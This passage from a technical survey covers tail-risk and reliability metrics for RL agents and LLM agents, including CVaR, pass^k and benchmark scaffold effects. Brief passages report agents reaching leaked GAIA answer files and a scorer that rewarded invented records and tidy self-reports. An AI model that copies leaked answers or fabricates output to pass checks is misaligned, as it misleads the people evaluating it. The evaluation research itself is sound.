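When every attempt in a group fails, the attempts differ only in the tiny extra reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies those differences. Extra rewards of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 give advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3, and so do rewards ten times larger. All eleven runs that kept both the extra reward and the division collapsed. In the household simulator, the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks. Varying the size of the extra reward over a tenfold range made no difference.

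Success in the larger models was rising before the collapse, so a developer watching drawdown would have seen nothing wrong until success began to fall. Wang's early-warning rule tracks the randomness of the model's outputs, its prediction accuracy and the length of its answers. In Wang's tests, it flagged all three collapses 13 to 73 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs. Three collapses is a small sample, but the rule was not fitted to them.

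Scores from before a disturbance may also fail to show which algorithm is fragile. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026), researchers briefly raised the learning rate while training PPO, SAC and TD3, which had performed comparably until then. PPO collapsed and never recovered, while SAC and TD3 stayed stable.

Spikes in training loss can accompany good results. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) covers 84 small language models, many of which saw their training texts in a deliberate order. It measures instability as the current training loss divided by the lowest loss so far, which is close to drawdown. Less stable models did not tend to gain less on later tests, as the rank correlations between instability and gains were between 0.10 and 0.20. The model with the best test results had worse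 spikes than several weaker ones. Sorting the texts probably caused some of the spikes, since the loss rises when harder texts arrive even if the model has not become worse. Other substitutes for performance need the same caution. In one group of runs that Smolyanskiy and Shock compared, the run with the worst late validation loss landed the spacecraft best, with a final average of +189.

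## Tail averages: quantiles and conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction, such as the worst 20%. The worst two of learner B's ten evaluations are 0.55 and 0.66, so its CVaR at 20% is 0.605. Learner A's worst two are 0.80 and 0.82, which gives 0.81. Unlike the nadir, CVaR uses more than one bad outcome, and the tester chooses a fraction instead of a limit. CVaR can be calculated for checkpoints, for the episodes of a finished agent, or for drawdowns, as Chan and colleagues did.

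A quantile marks the edge of the tail. Performance is at or below the 20% quantile in 20% of cases. This quantile is 0.66 for learner B and 0.82 for learner A. Banks apply the same idea to losses and call it value at risk. They usually name it by the share of outcomes outside the tail, so a 95% value at risk is the edge of the worst 5%.

As Acerbi and Tasche (2001) explain in *Expected Shortfall*, value at risk is the smallest loss in the worst 5% of cases, while CVaR is the average loss in those cases. If learner B's worst score had been 0 instead of 0.55, its 20% quantile would still be 0.66, but its CVaR would fall from 0.605 to 0.33.

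For performance X and a worst fraction α, the formulas are:

q_α = the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ α

CVaR_α = (1/α) × ∫₀^α q_u du

The integral averages the quantiles for every fraction u up to α, so it also works when the tail isn't a whole number of outcomes. The worst 25% of ten evaluations is 2.5 evaluations, so learner B's CVaR is (0.55 + 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.90)/2.5 = 0.664. Many testers instead round to a whole number of evaluations, which gives 0.605 for two or 0.703 for three. With thousands of outcomes, the difference is negligible.

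Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a form that is easier to use in training. They wrote it for losses. For performance it becomes

CVaR_α = max over c of [c − (1/α) × E[max(0, c − X)]]

E means the expected value, so the last term is the average shortfall below a limit c. For learner B and c = 0.66, only one score is below the limit, by 0.11. The average shortfall is therefore 0.011, which gives 0.66 − 0.011/0.2 = 0.605. A limit of 0.60 or 0.92 gives only 0.575.

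The formula works because raising c by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and increases the second term, which is subtracted, by that amount times (share of outcomes below c)/α. Raising c therefore increases the formula's value until a fraction α of the outcomes is below c. For learner B, any c from 0.66 to 0.90 gives 0.605, because exactly two scores are below any c between those values. Different definitions of a quantile would pick different numbers from this range, but they all give the same CVaR.

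With this formula, a computer can adjust c and the agent's parameters together, without finding the quantile first. But Rockafellar and Uryasev's guarantee of finding the best solution requires a convex loss, and a neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters.

### When many outcomes are tied

A common shortcut defines CVaR as the average of all outcomes at the quantile or worse. For violation counts, this average can be far too low because many episodes have the same count. Suppose an agent commits four violations in each of 5 episodes out of 100 and none in the other 95. Its worst ten episodes average 2 violations. But the 90th percentile is zero, and every episode has zero or more violations, so the shortcut averages all 100 episodes and gives 0.2.

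Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, solves this by including only as many of the tied outcomes as it takes to fill the chosen fraction. The integral formula does this automatically. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) presents the shortcut and the integral as equal, which is correct for continuous costs but not always for counts. The shortcut never gives a higher risk than the true CVaR, so any error makes an agent look safer than it is.

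### Two components that fail separately

A quantile can also mislead when a developer combines parts that were tested separately. Suppose two independent components each fail in 4% of episodes, and each failure causes a loss of 100. One component alone causes no loss in 96% of episodes, so its 95% value at risk is zero. Both work in only 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16% of episodes, so the pair's 95% value at risk is 100.

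| Measure for the worst 5% | One component | Sum of the two separate figures | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Shortcut average | 4 | 8 | 102 |
| CVaR | 80 | 160 | 103.2 |

For one component, the worst 5% of episodes consists of the 4% with a loss of 100 and another 1% with no loss, so the CVaR is 80. For the pair, both components fail in 0.16% of episodes, for a loss of 200. The other 4.84% of episodes in the tail have a loss of 100, so the CVaR is 103.2.

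The CVaR of the pair is less than the sum of the separate CVaRs. It can never be more than the sum, a property called subadditivity. In the ten episodes with the worst combined loss, the first component's losses can't add up to more than they do in its own ten worst episodes, and the same is true of the second component. A company that tests its components separately can therefore add up their CVaRs to get an upper limit on the CVaR of the whole system. If it adds up values at risk instead, it may conclude that a risky system has no risk.

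Subadditivity is one of four conditions for a coherent risk measure. The other three are that an agent whose losses are never larger than another's has no higher risk, that doubling every loss doubles the risk, and that adding a fixed amount to every loss adds the same amount to the risk. Acerbi and Tasche (2002) proved in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that CVaR meets all four for any loss distribution. They also gave an example with two risky bonds in which value at risk and the shortcut average both violate subadditivity.

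Another familiar measure, the mean loss plus two standard deviations, isn't coherent either. Suppose one agent always has a loss of zero, while another has zero loss in 99% of episodes and a gain of 100 in the rest. The second agent is never worse, but its risk by this measure is −1 + 2 × 9.95 = 18.9, against 0 for the first, because its occasional gains raise the standard deviation.

Rockafellar notes that the doubling condition for coherence is disputed, and an accident that injures 200 people may well be more than twice as bad as one that injures 100. The upper limit also applies only when the total loss is the sum of the separate losses. If a brake and its backup each need only a small repair when one fails, but a crash follows when both fail, their separate CVaRs put no limit on the harm from the crash.

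### Choosing the fraction

As the fraction shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the minimum, or worst possible outcome, and at 100% it equals the mean.

| Fraction of evaluations | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% (the minimum) | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Worst 20% | 0.81 | 0.605 |
| Worst 30% | 0.82 | 0.703 |
| Worst 50% | 0.834 | 0.782 |
| All (the mean) | 0.857 | 0.857 |

Both extremes, the mean and the worst case, are coherent risk measures, but Rockafellar considers the first too weak and the second too severe for most purposes. Nobody would be satisfied with a building that meets its safety requirements only on average, but engineers might find no design that is guaranteed to survive every conceivable earthquake.

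Choosing a fraction between these ends is a judgement about harm, because CVaR averages the outcomes in the tail, so milder ones can still offset worse ones. Suppose that in 1,000 episodes one agent causes a single loss of 1,000 and another causes 100 losses of 10. Over the worst 10% of episodes, both agents have a CVaR of 10. Over the worst 1%, the first agent's CVaR is 100 and the second's is still 10. If the losses are spoiled boxes, the two agents are about equally bad and the larger fraction is fine. If a loss of 10 is a bruise and a loss of 1,000 is a death, the smaller fraction is better, although it averages only ten of the 1,000 episodes.

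Small changes in the fraction affect CVaR less than they affect a quantile. For one of the components above, the value at risk jumps from 0 to 100 as the fraction falls below 4%, while CVaR rises steadily from 80 at 5% to 100 at 4%. CVaR's weighting still cuts off abruptly, since every outcome in the tail gets equal weight and the rest get none. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes CVaR as a special case of spectral risk measures, which can instead increase the weight gradually towards the worst outcomes.

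### Limiting the average or the tail

Much of safe reinforcement learning limits an agent's mean cost per episode, E[C] ≤ d. A CVaR limit applies to the average cost of the worst episodes. The policy described earlier, which costs 900 in 1% of episodes and nothing in the rest, has a mean cost of 9 and meets a limit of 10 on the mean. Its worst 5% of episodes cost 180 on average, so it fails the same limit on CVaR.

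Limiting tail costs makes training harder because only the worst episodes carry information about them. According to *BCPPO* (2026), the training signal can get noisier in inverse proportion to the fraction of episodes in the tail. Some methods avoid this by assuming a shape for the cost distribution. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that one such method, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, assumes a normal distribution, which may not fit costs with extreme values or several peaks. For the policy above, a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put the average cost of the worst 1% at about 248 instead of 900. Other methods learn the whole cost distribution.

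### Agents that are ethical on average

In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) tested whether agents that look equally ethical on average differ in their worst episodes. Their agents played Craftax, a survival game in which breaking an ethical rule often earns points. One rule forbade killing harmless creatures such as cows, which are easy food. Another limited how much wood an agent could cut. A third forbade attacking hostile creatures more than five tiles away, but even agents without ethical training almost never did this, so the researchers learned little from it.

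They compared four approaches: penalties that in some versions ended the episode, a range of fixed prices per violation, a Lagrangian method, and a budget for each episode. The Lagrangian method is the primal-dual algorithm described earlier, which adjusts the price until the mean number of violations meets a limit. The budget method maximises the average over episodes of

utility = g(v) × R − v

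where R is the episode's game score, v is its number of violations, and g(v) is close to 1 within the budget and close to 0 beyond it. Suppose the budget is one violation and an agent commits ten in one episode and none in the next nine. Its mean of one violation per episode would satisfy a limit on the mean, but under the budget method it loses nearly all credit for the bad episode's score.

The methods were indistinguishable when compared in the usual way, by mean score and mean violations. An agent without ethical training averaged 37.1 points and killed a harmless creature in 95% of episodes. Every method scored 5–6 points lower when it nearly eliminated these killings.

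An agent can usually reduce its violations by accepting a lower score, so Singh and colleagues compared the tails of agents with similar mean scores. The table shows the results for the rule against killing, from about 2,400 episodes per method over three seeds.

| Training method | Mean score | Episodes with any violation | Episodes with more than one | Mean violations in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
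| Budget of one per episode | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, mean limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed price | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The budget agent's advantage is that it very rarely killed twice in an episode. The share of episodes with any violation doesn't show this, because the agent was allowed one killing per episode and often used it. Another table in the paper gives this share as 48% for both the budget agent and the Lagrangian agent. In the worst 240 episodes, the budget agent made about 10 extra killings and the Lagrangian agent made 34. The difference is small, but larger than the variation between seeds would explain.

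The fixed-price agent's tail is much worse, although its score was also a point higher. This mismatch probably makes the fixed-price agent look worse, since some of the extra points likely came from extra killings, though Singh and colleagues think it favors the fixed-price agent. Another fixed-price agent scored 32.9 and had a tail average of 1.18. Linear interpolation between the two fixed-price agents gives an estimated tail average of about 1.7 at a score of 34.2, still well above the budget agent's 1.04.

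The budget agent also received its running totals of points and penalties as an extra input. To check whether this explained its advantage, the researchers gave the same input to an agent trained with a fixed penalty weight. That agent had a tail average of 1.12 at a score of 32.5, close to that of a fixed-weight agent without the input at a similar score. The input alone therefore made little difference, though this check was at a lower score than the main comparison.

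Raising the budget from one violation to two and then four did not raise the score, but the tail average rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and 2.10. Most of the incentive was in the first killing. The gap between methods was larger for the limit on wood. At a score of about 34.5, the worst 10% of episodes averaged 1.14 violations for the budget agent and 3.73 for the Lagrangian agent. But one seed collapsed in that experiment, and the budget agents used little of their budget.

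These comparisons depend on counting every violation. The game itself records only the first killing of each kind of creature in an episode, so an agent that kills twenty cows gets the same count as one that kills a single cow. With only one kind of creature, every count would be 0 or 1, and the mean m would determine both the standard deviation, √(m(1 − m)), and the average of the worst 10%, which is the smaller of 10m and 1. Two agents with the same mean would then always have the same tail, and all three agents in the table would have a tail average of 1. Singh and colleagues therefore counted each killing separately. They also let episodes continue after a violation, since stopping them would have capped the counts too.

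The shortcut average would also have hidden most of the difference between the budget and Lagrangian agents. The cutoff for the worst 10% of episodes is one violation for both agents, so the shortcut would average all episodes with at least one violation. From the table, this gives about 1.01 for the budget agent and 1.03 for the Lagrangian agent, instead of 1.04 and 1.14.

### Worst episodes in cyber defence

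Bates and colleagues also measured tails in their study of simulated network defence. They tested each finished agent in 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. They scored each episode by the average number of compromised machines per step, including machines that the attacker took over and the defender restored within the same step. They then averaged the scores of the worst 5% of episodes.

In the simpler of the two simulators, the tail average added little information beyond the mean. Averaged over networks of 2 to 50 machines, the worst 5% of episodes were only 5–8% worse than the mean for every reward, and both measures ranked the five rewards in the same order. The best reward, which gave +1 for a clean network and −1 for a fully compromised one, had a mean of 2.00 machines and a tail average of 2.16.

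This tail covers only the variation between episodes of the same agent. On the 50-machine network with the defender moving first, 23 of the 25 agents trained with the +1 reward alone kept the network completely clean. The mean over all 25 was 1.36 compromised machines, so the other two must have averaged 17.

In the second simulator, MiniCAGE, considering the tail of the results changed the agents' ranking. MiniCAGE represents a company network of 13 machines, including users' computers, enterprise machines and an operational server that the attacker wants to disrupt. The agents in the table learned with PPO.

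| Reward at each step | Mean compromised machines | Mean in the worst 5% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| +1 if the network is clean and the attacker confined to the users' part | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| The same, and −1 if the attacker disrupts the server | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| The simulator's standard reward, with many separate penalties | 1.41 | 2.02 |
| −1 if the attacker disrupts the server | 2.77 | 3.64 |

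The reward with the best mean had a tail average about 50% higher than the standard reward's. Agents trained with DQN showed the same pattern: a mean of 1.48 with a tail average of 2.97, compared with a mean of 1.57 and a tail average of 2.32. Bates and colleagues conclude that well-chosen sparse rewards produce agents with lower risk. Their results support this in the simpler simulator, but not in MiniCAGE.

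They attribute the worse tail to attacks on the operational server. Attackers disrupted it 0.28 times per episode against agents trained with the first reward in the table, and 0.03 times against agents trained with the standard reward. These disruptions explain the scores under the standard reward, which penalizes them heavily. The first reward's agents had a better median score than the standard agents (−0.97 against −1.09) but a worse mean (−1.37 against −0.99), as one would expect if a few episodes went very badly. The disruptions explain the tail of compromised machines less well, because that count treats the server as just one machine.

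The standard agents protected the server but gave up much of the network around it. Attackers gained privileged access to enterprise machines 21.8 times per episode, compared with 1.3 times under the first reward. Bates and colleagues consider that strategy untenable for a real company, and suggest that more tuning might help the sparse-reward agents protect the server. A company that could survive losing its enterprise machines but not its server might still prefer the standard agents. To compare how much the agents' worst episodes would harm that company, a tester would have to weight each machine by its importance before calculating CVaR.

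## Repeated attempts by an agent that no longer learns

An agent whose parameters never change can still succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and one different word early on can lead to a different plan. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, but the results vary even when it is set to zero. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes the remaining variation to causes such as rounding errors that change with the load on the server.

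Testers use three measures for repeated attempts:

- **pass@k:** the probability that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds
- **pass^k:** the probability that all k attempts succeed
- **share above a threshold:** the fraction of runs that score at least a stated level

For a single attempt, pass@k and pass^k both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several versions of a program and keep one that works, while pass^k suits an airline whose agent issues refunds with nobody checking. The share above a threshold is also a success rate, with success defined as exceeding the threshold.

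### The same mean with a different pass^k

If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A benchmark's figure is the average of these values over its tasks, so it depends on how the successes are spread across them. The three invented agents in the table all succeed in 90% of attempts.

| Success rate on each task | pass^8 | pass@8 |
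|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 43% | over 99.9% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 58% | over 99.9% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

For the second agent, pass^8 is 0.8^8, or 17%, on the harder tasks and 100% on the rest, which averages to 58%. The first and third agents have the lowest and highest possible pass^8 for their mean, since an agent with a mean success rate of m can't have a pass^k below m^k or above m. The third agent always fails a tenth of its tasks, but a company that knows which ones can give them to people.

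Real agents can be far from the lower extreme. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites results for GPT-4o on τ-bench, a test of simulated customer service. On its retail tasks, the model succeeded in 61% of single attempts and had a pass^8 of 25%. If it had been equally likely to succeed at every task, pass^8 would have been 2%.

A tester has to estimate pass^k from a limited number of attempts. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, an unbiased estimate is

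pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The estimate is the share of those choices that contain no failure. The matching estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

Suppose an agent succeeds in nine of ten attempts. Of the 45 ways to choose eight of those attempts, nine leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^8, the probability that eight attempts all succeed, is 20%. An agent with a true success rate of 90% will sometimes get this low estimate, but it also succeeds in all ten attempts 35% of the time, and its estimate is then 100%. Over many such tests, its estimates average 0.9^8, or about 43%, which is the true value. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power would instead give 55% on average, which overstates the agent's reliability.

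The estimate needs at least k attempts per task. Nobody can get an unbiased estimate of pass^8 from five attempts.

All of this assumes the attempts are independent. Suppose an agent works perfectly on nine days in ten, but on the tenth a faulty connection makes every attempt fail. Eight attempts on eight different days all succeed 43% of the time, whereas eight attempts on the same day all succeed 90% of the time. A tester who made all the attempts in one morning would probably see no failures. Khanal and colleagues tested for independence in their own data and report systematic violations.

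*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models three times on each of 199 tasks and counted an attempt as passed if it scored above 0.75. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass^3, at 70.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score. Making some of the agents' tools return errors left pass@3 about the same but lowered pass^3 by up to 24 percentage points.

Simple arithmetic could explain most of that contrast. If the success rate on every task falls from 90% to 80%, pass@3 falls only from 99.9% to 99.2%, but pass^3 falls from 73% to 51%. The result therefore shows that pass@3 can miss a decline users would notice, but not that errors harm consistency in particular.

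### Two tail measures that disagree

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) compares tail measures on ComtradeBench, a test in which an agent collects trade records from a simulated online service. The agent has to download every page, remove duplicates and rows of totals, and submit the cleaned records. Depending on the task, the service returns errors, repeats records or changes what a page contains.

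They tested eight models on five tasks with ten seeds each, for a total of 50 runs per model. The seeds determine the simulated data and faults, not the model's training. Each of a task's ten runs therefore uses a different version of the task, so the runs differ because of these changes as well as the model's own randomness.

The score, F1, combines precision, the share of submitted records that are correct, with recall, the share of the true records that the agent submitted:

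F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that submits only correct records but misses a third of them scores 0.80. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Model | Mean | CVaR (worst 20%) | Minimum | Share of runs above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.974 | 0.869 | 0.824 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 0.930 | 0.720 | 0.000 | 0.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.924 | 0.799 | 0.787 | 0.60 |
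| GPT-4o | 0.805 | 0.320 | 0.000 | 0.48 |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 have almost the same mean. Haiku is more reliable by CVaR and the minimum, but GPT-5 has more runs above 0.9.

The disagreement comes from a single GPT-5 run, which scored zero on a task that mixed several kinds of fault. The worst 20% of 50 runs is ten runs. GPT-5's worst ten were that zero and nine scores of 0.80, while Haiku's were nine scores of 0.80 and one of 0.787. If the zero had been 0.81, as in three of GPT-5's other runs on the task, GPT-5's CVaR would have been 0.801, slightly better than Haiku's.

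The share of runs scoring above 0.9 ignores how far a run falls short, so a score of 0 counts the same as 0.824. GPT-5 and Haiku each scored 1 in all 30 runs of the three easier tasks. On the mixed-fault task, GPT-5 scored 1 in six of ten runs, while Haiku scored 0.824 every time. GPT-5 therefore has 36 runs above 0.9 and Haiku has 30. This ranking depends on the threshold, as Haiku leads by 80% to 74% at 0.82 and by 100% to 98% at 0.5.

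We can also treat the ten runs of each task as repeated attempts and count a score above 0.9 as a success. On the mixed-fault task, GPT-5 succeeds in six of ten runs, which gives a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of 17%. Averaged over all five tasks, GPT-5 leads Haiku by 12 points on single attempts, 19 points on pass@3 and 3 points on pass^3.

If users can do little with an incomplete set of records, GPT-5 is the better choice, because it delivers a complete set more often. If users can work with most of the records but an empty result would do serious harm, Haiku looks better. But one zero in 50 runs is weak evidence that GPT-5 is more likely to collapse. A model that collapses in 2% of runs has a 36% chance of getting through 50 runs without a collapse, so Haiku could have the same weakness. Also, Haiku ran at temperature zero, while GPT-5 ran at its provider's default because its interface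 rejected the setting.

The evidence about GPT-4o is stronger, because Zhang and colleagues tested it 30 times on removing duplicates, the task it failed most. It got a perfect score in 14 runs and zero in 16. In every run, GPT-4o first requested page 0, although the pages start at 1, and the service returned an error message that included a prompt to try again. In the 14 successful runs, it tried page 1 after three or four rejections. In the other 16, it repeated the same request four to nine times, then gave up and submitted an empty file.

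From these 30 runs, the estimated pass@8 is 99.8% and the estimated pass^8 is 0.05%. GPT-4o would be fairly useful on this task to someone who checks the result and tries again, especially since the failure to fetch the data appeared in its log, but nearly useless to someone who needs eight good files in a row.

An agent can also score consistently because it fails in the same way each time. On the task with changing pages, several models scored 0.80 almost every time because they submitted clean records but left out a third of the true ones. A user might prefer an empty file to an incomplete one that looks finished, even though the empty file scores zero.

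### When the surrounding software does the work

The original version of ComtradeBench showed almost none of these differences. In that version, the agent's scaffold (the software that connects its model to its tools) retried failed requests, fetched all the pages, removed the duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 points out of 100, and a simple script with no language model averaged 96.8.

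A separate fault was that the scorer never compared the submitted records with the true ones. It checked the format of the submission and the agent's own account of its work. Zhang and colleagues submitted invented records in the right format, which scored 0.987, the same as the correct records. An empty file with a tidy log scored 0.648.

To separate the two problems, they ran seven of the models on the duplicates task with each combination of scaffold and scorer, using five seeds. The table shows four of the models.

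| Model | Old scaffold, F1 | Old scaffold, old scorer | Model does the work, F1 | Model does the work, old scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.768 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.400 | 0.614 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.523 |

With the old scaffold, all seven models submitted identical files, so no scorer could have distinguished between them. When the models did the work themselves, the old scorer gave Sonnet and GPT-5 different scores, although both had submitted perfect records, and gave Llama more than half marks for submissions with no correct records. A tail measure calculated from the original scores would have been as uninformative as the mean.

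A company that wants clean trade records should probably use the old scaffold, since it got perfect results with every model. But its scores measure the model and scaffold together, so a developer who moves the model to different software can't rely on them.

The scaffold may matter on other tests too. On 15 τ-bench retail tasks, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's success rate from 67% to 40%. But none of the differences between scaffolds was statistically significant, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate went from 73% to 87% when the researchers repeated one of its tests without changing anything. τ-bench's scorer checks what the agent changed, but an agent that does nothing still passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks. It passes them every time, so its pass^k is about 4% for every k.

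### Does consistency improve with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency by giving each model the same tasks five times. The first version of their paper, from February 2026, covered 14 models. The final version covers 15, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web and working with files. In the τ-bench tasks, simulated customers ask for refunds and changes to bookings. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

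Let p̂_t be the share of the five runs that succeed on task t, and let T be the number of tasks. Then

outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ_t (2p̂_t − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent by this measure, so the score is only useful alongside accuracy.

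Using only five runs also makes the score too high. An agent that succeeds or fails with equal probability should score 0, but it averages 0.20 because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all have the same outcome. With K runs per task, the corrected score is (K × score − 1)/(K − 1), which lowers 0.83 to 0.79. The correction doesn't change the agents' ranking, since each had five runs.

The February version contained a larger error, which four readers pointed out. Its formula for outcome consistency gave zero to every task on which the five runs didn't all agree, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the team's current results. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency from 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, their summary of that version, but those figures are the shares of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome.

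In the tracker's corrected results, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent succeeds only 16.7% of the time but has a consistency of 0.80, because it mostly fails at the same tasks each time. Of the five agents with an accuracy above 70%, four have a consistency above 0.80. Apart from the least accurate agent, all the others are at 0.73 or below. The most accurate agents therefore tend to be more consistent, though this is partly automatic, since the outcomes of an agent that nearly always succeeds can't vary much between attempts.

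The agents also varied more in the order of their actions than in the kinds of action they took, which could make their work harder to audit even when the result is right.

The team's main conclusion is that reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness (how well accuracy holds up when tools fail or someone rewords the instructions), and predictability (how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results). They leave out safety violations so that the average doesn't hide rare but severe ones.

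The newest models in the tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All are noticeably more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA. The tracker has no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or for Claude Fable 5, which did best on ComtradeBench.

The two rates of progress are hard to compare because the scales differ. From the lowest-ranked agent to the highest, accuracy rises from 16.7% to 74.6%, and reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. But reliability starts much closer to its maximum, so its increase closes 58% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 70% for accuracy. By that measure reliability still lags, but by much less than the raw figures suggest.

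Rabanser and colleagues raise a similar doubt themselves. They don't expect agents to become perfectly reliable in about three years, as they would if the trend continued in a straight line, because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They also consider whether high accuracy could make consistency unimportant, and estimate that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%.

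While preparing the final version, the team found that agents could sometimes reach the GAIA answers in a file on the test computer or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. An agent that copies an answer five times would look both accurate and consistent, so the GAIA results may overstate both qualities. The team has since removed the answers from the file and blocked common websites that carry them.

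### Breaking down partway through a task

Most steps in a long task have to go right. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, independently, and the agent could never repair a mistake, it would complete a 50-step task 61% of the time and complete it three times in a row only 22% of the time. Real agents can repair some mistakes, but Khanal and colleagues point out that a confused agent tends to stay confused.

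They tested ten open-source models on 396 tasks, ranging from jobs that take a person up to five minutes to jobs of two hours or more. Each model had three attempts at each task with each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed episodes. Scores included partial credit for finished subtasks. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71, so task length alone doesn't determine how far scores fall.

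To find the moment when an attempt falls apart, they defined the meltdown onset point. It depends on the variety of tools the agent has used in its last few calls. Let p_i be the share of the last w calls that used tool i. The entropy at step t is

H(t) = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

and the meltdown onset point is the first step at which

H(t) > θ and H(t) − H(t − w) > δ

The first condition requires the recent calls to be varied, and the second requires a sudden increase in variety. The researchers used a window of five calls and chose the limits θ and δ to match episodes that people had labelled as meltdowns.

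Suppose an agent reads files four times and edits once. The entropy of those five calls is 0.72 bits. If its next five calls use five different tools, the entropy rises to 2.32 bits. If we set θ to 1.5 and δ to 1 for illustration, the meltdown begins no later than the tenth call.

This measure can miss a stuck agent. GPT-4o's repeated requests for page 0 on ComtradeBench all used the same tool, so their entropy was zero and no limit would have flagged them. Khanal and colleagues do count looping over the same calls as a form of meltdown, so a tester should probably add a separate rule for repeated identical calls. The measure can also raise a false alarm when an agent finishes reading and moves on to editing, testing and submitting its work.

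The strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to more ambitious plans with many steps. Another possibility is that these models use a wider range of tools, which raises the entropy even when the work is going well.

A developer could stop an attempt early when entropy rises and start again. That would help only if few of the stopped attempts would have succeeded, so the developer should first let some attempts with rising entropy run to the end and count how many succeed.

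## Comparing worst cases across training seeds

The same training recipe can produce a good agent from one seed and a useless one from another. If one run in ten collapses, a developer who trains three seeds has a 73% chance (0.9³) of seeing no collapse, and needs 29 seeds for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that 3 to 10 runs per task are the norm in deep reinforcement learning, mostly because training takes so much computing. Five runs on each of about 50 Atari games take more than 1,000 days on a graphics card.

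### What a clean record rules out

If a recipe's true failure rate is q and its runs are independent, all n runs succeed with probability (1 − q)^n. After n runs without a failure, we can rule out, at the usual 95% level, any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate solves (1 − q)^n = 0.05, which gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

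| Runs, none of which failed | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Chance of missing a failure that affects one run in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% |
| 3 | 63% | 73% |
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 29 | 10% | 5% |
| 100 | 3% | under 0.01% |

In the robot study by Yardımcı and Çoğurcu, the noise controller lost no task in any of its three main runs under the pooled definition. A controller that lost a task in 60% of its runs would still complete three runs without losing one about 6% of the time.

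Testing a model on more rollouts doesn't replace doing more training runs. *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026) tests each robot model on 1,500 rollouts, which keeps the standard error of a success rate below about 1.3 percentage points. But each condition had only one training run, and one clean run rules out only failure rates above 95% across training runs.

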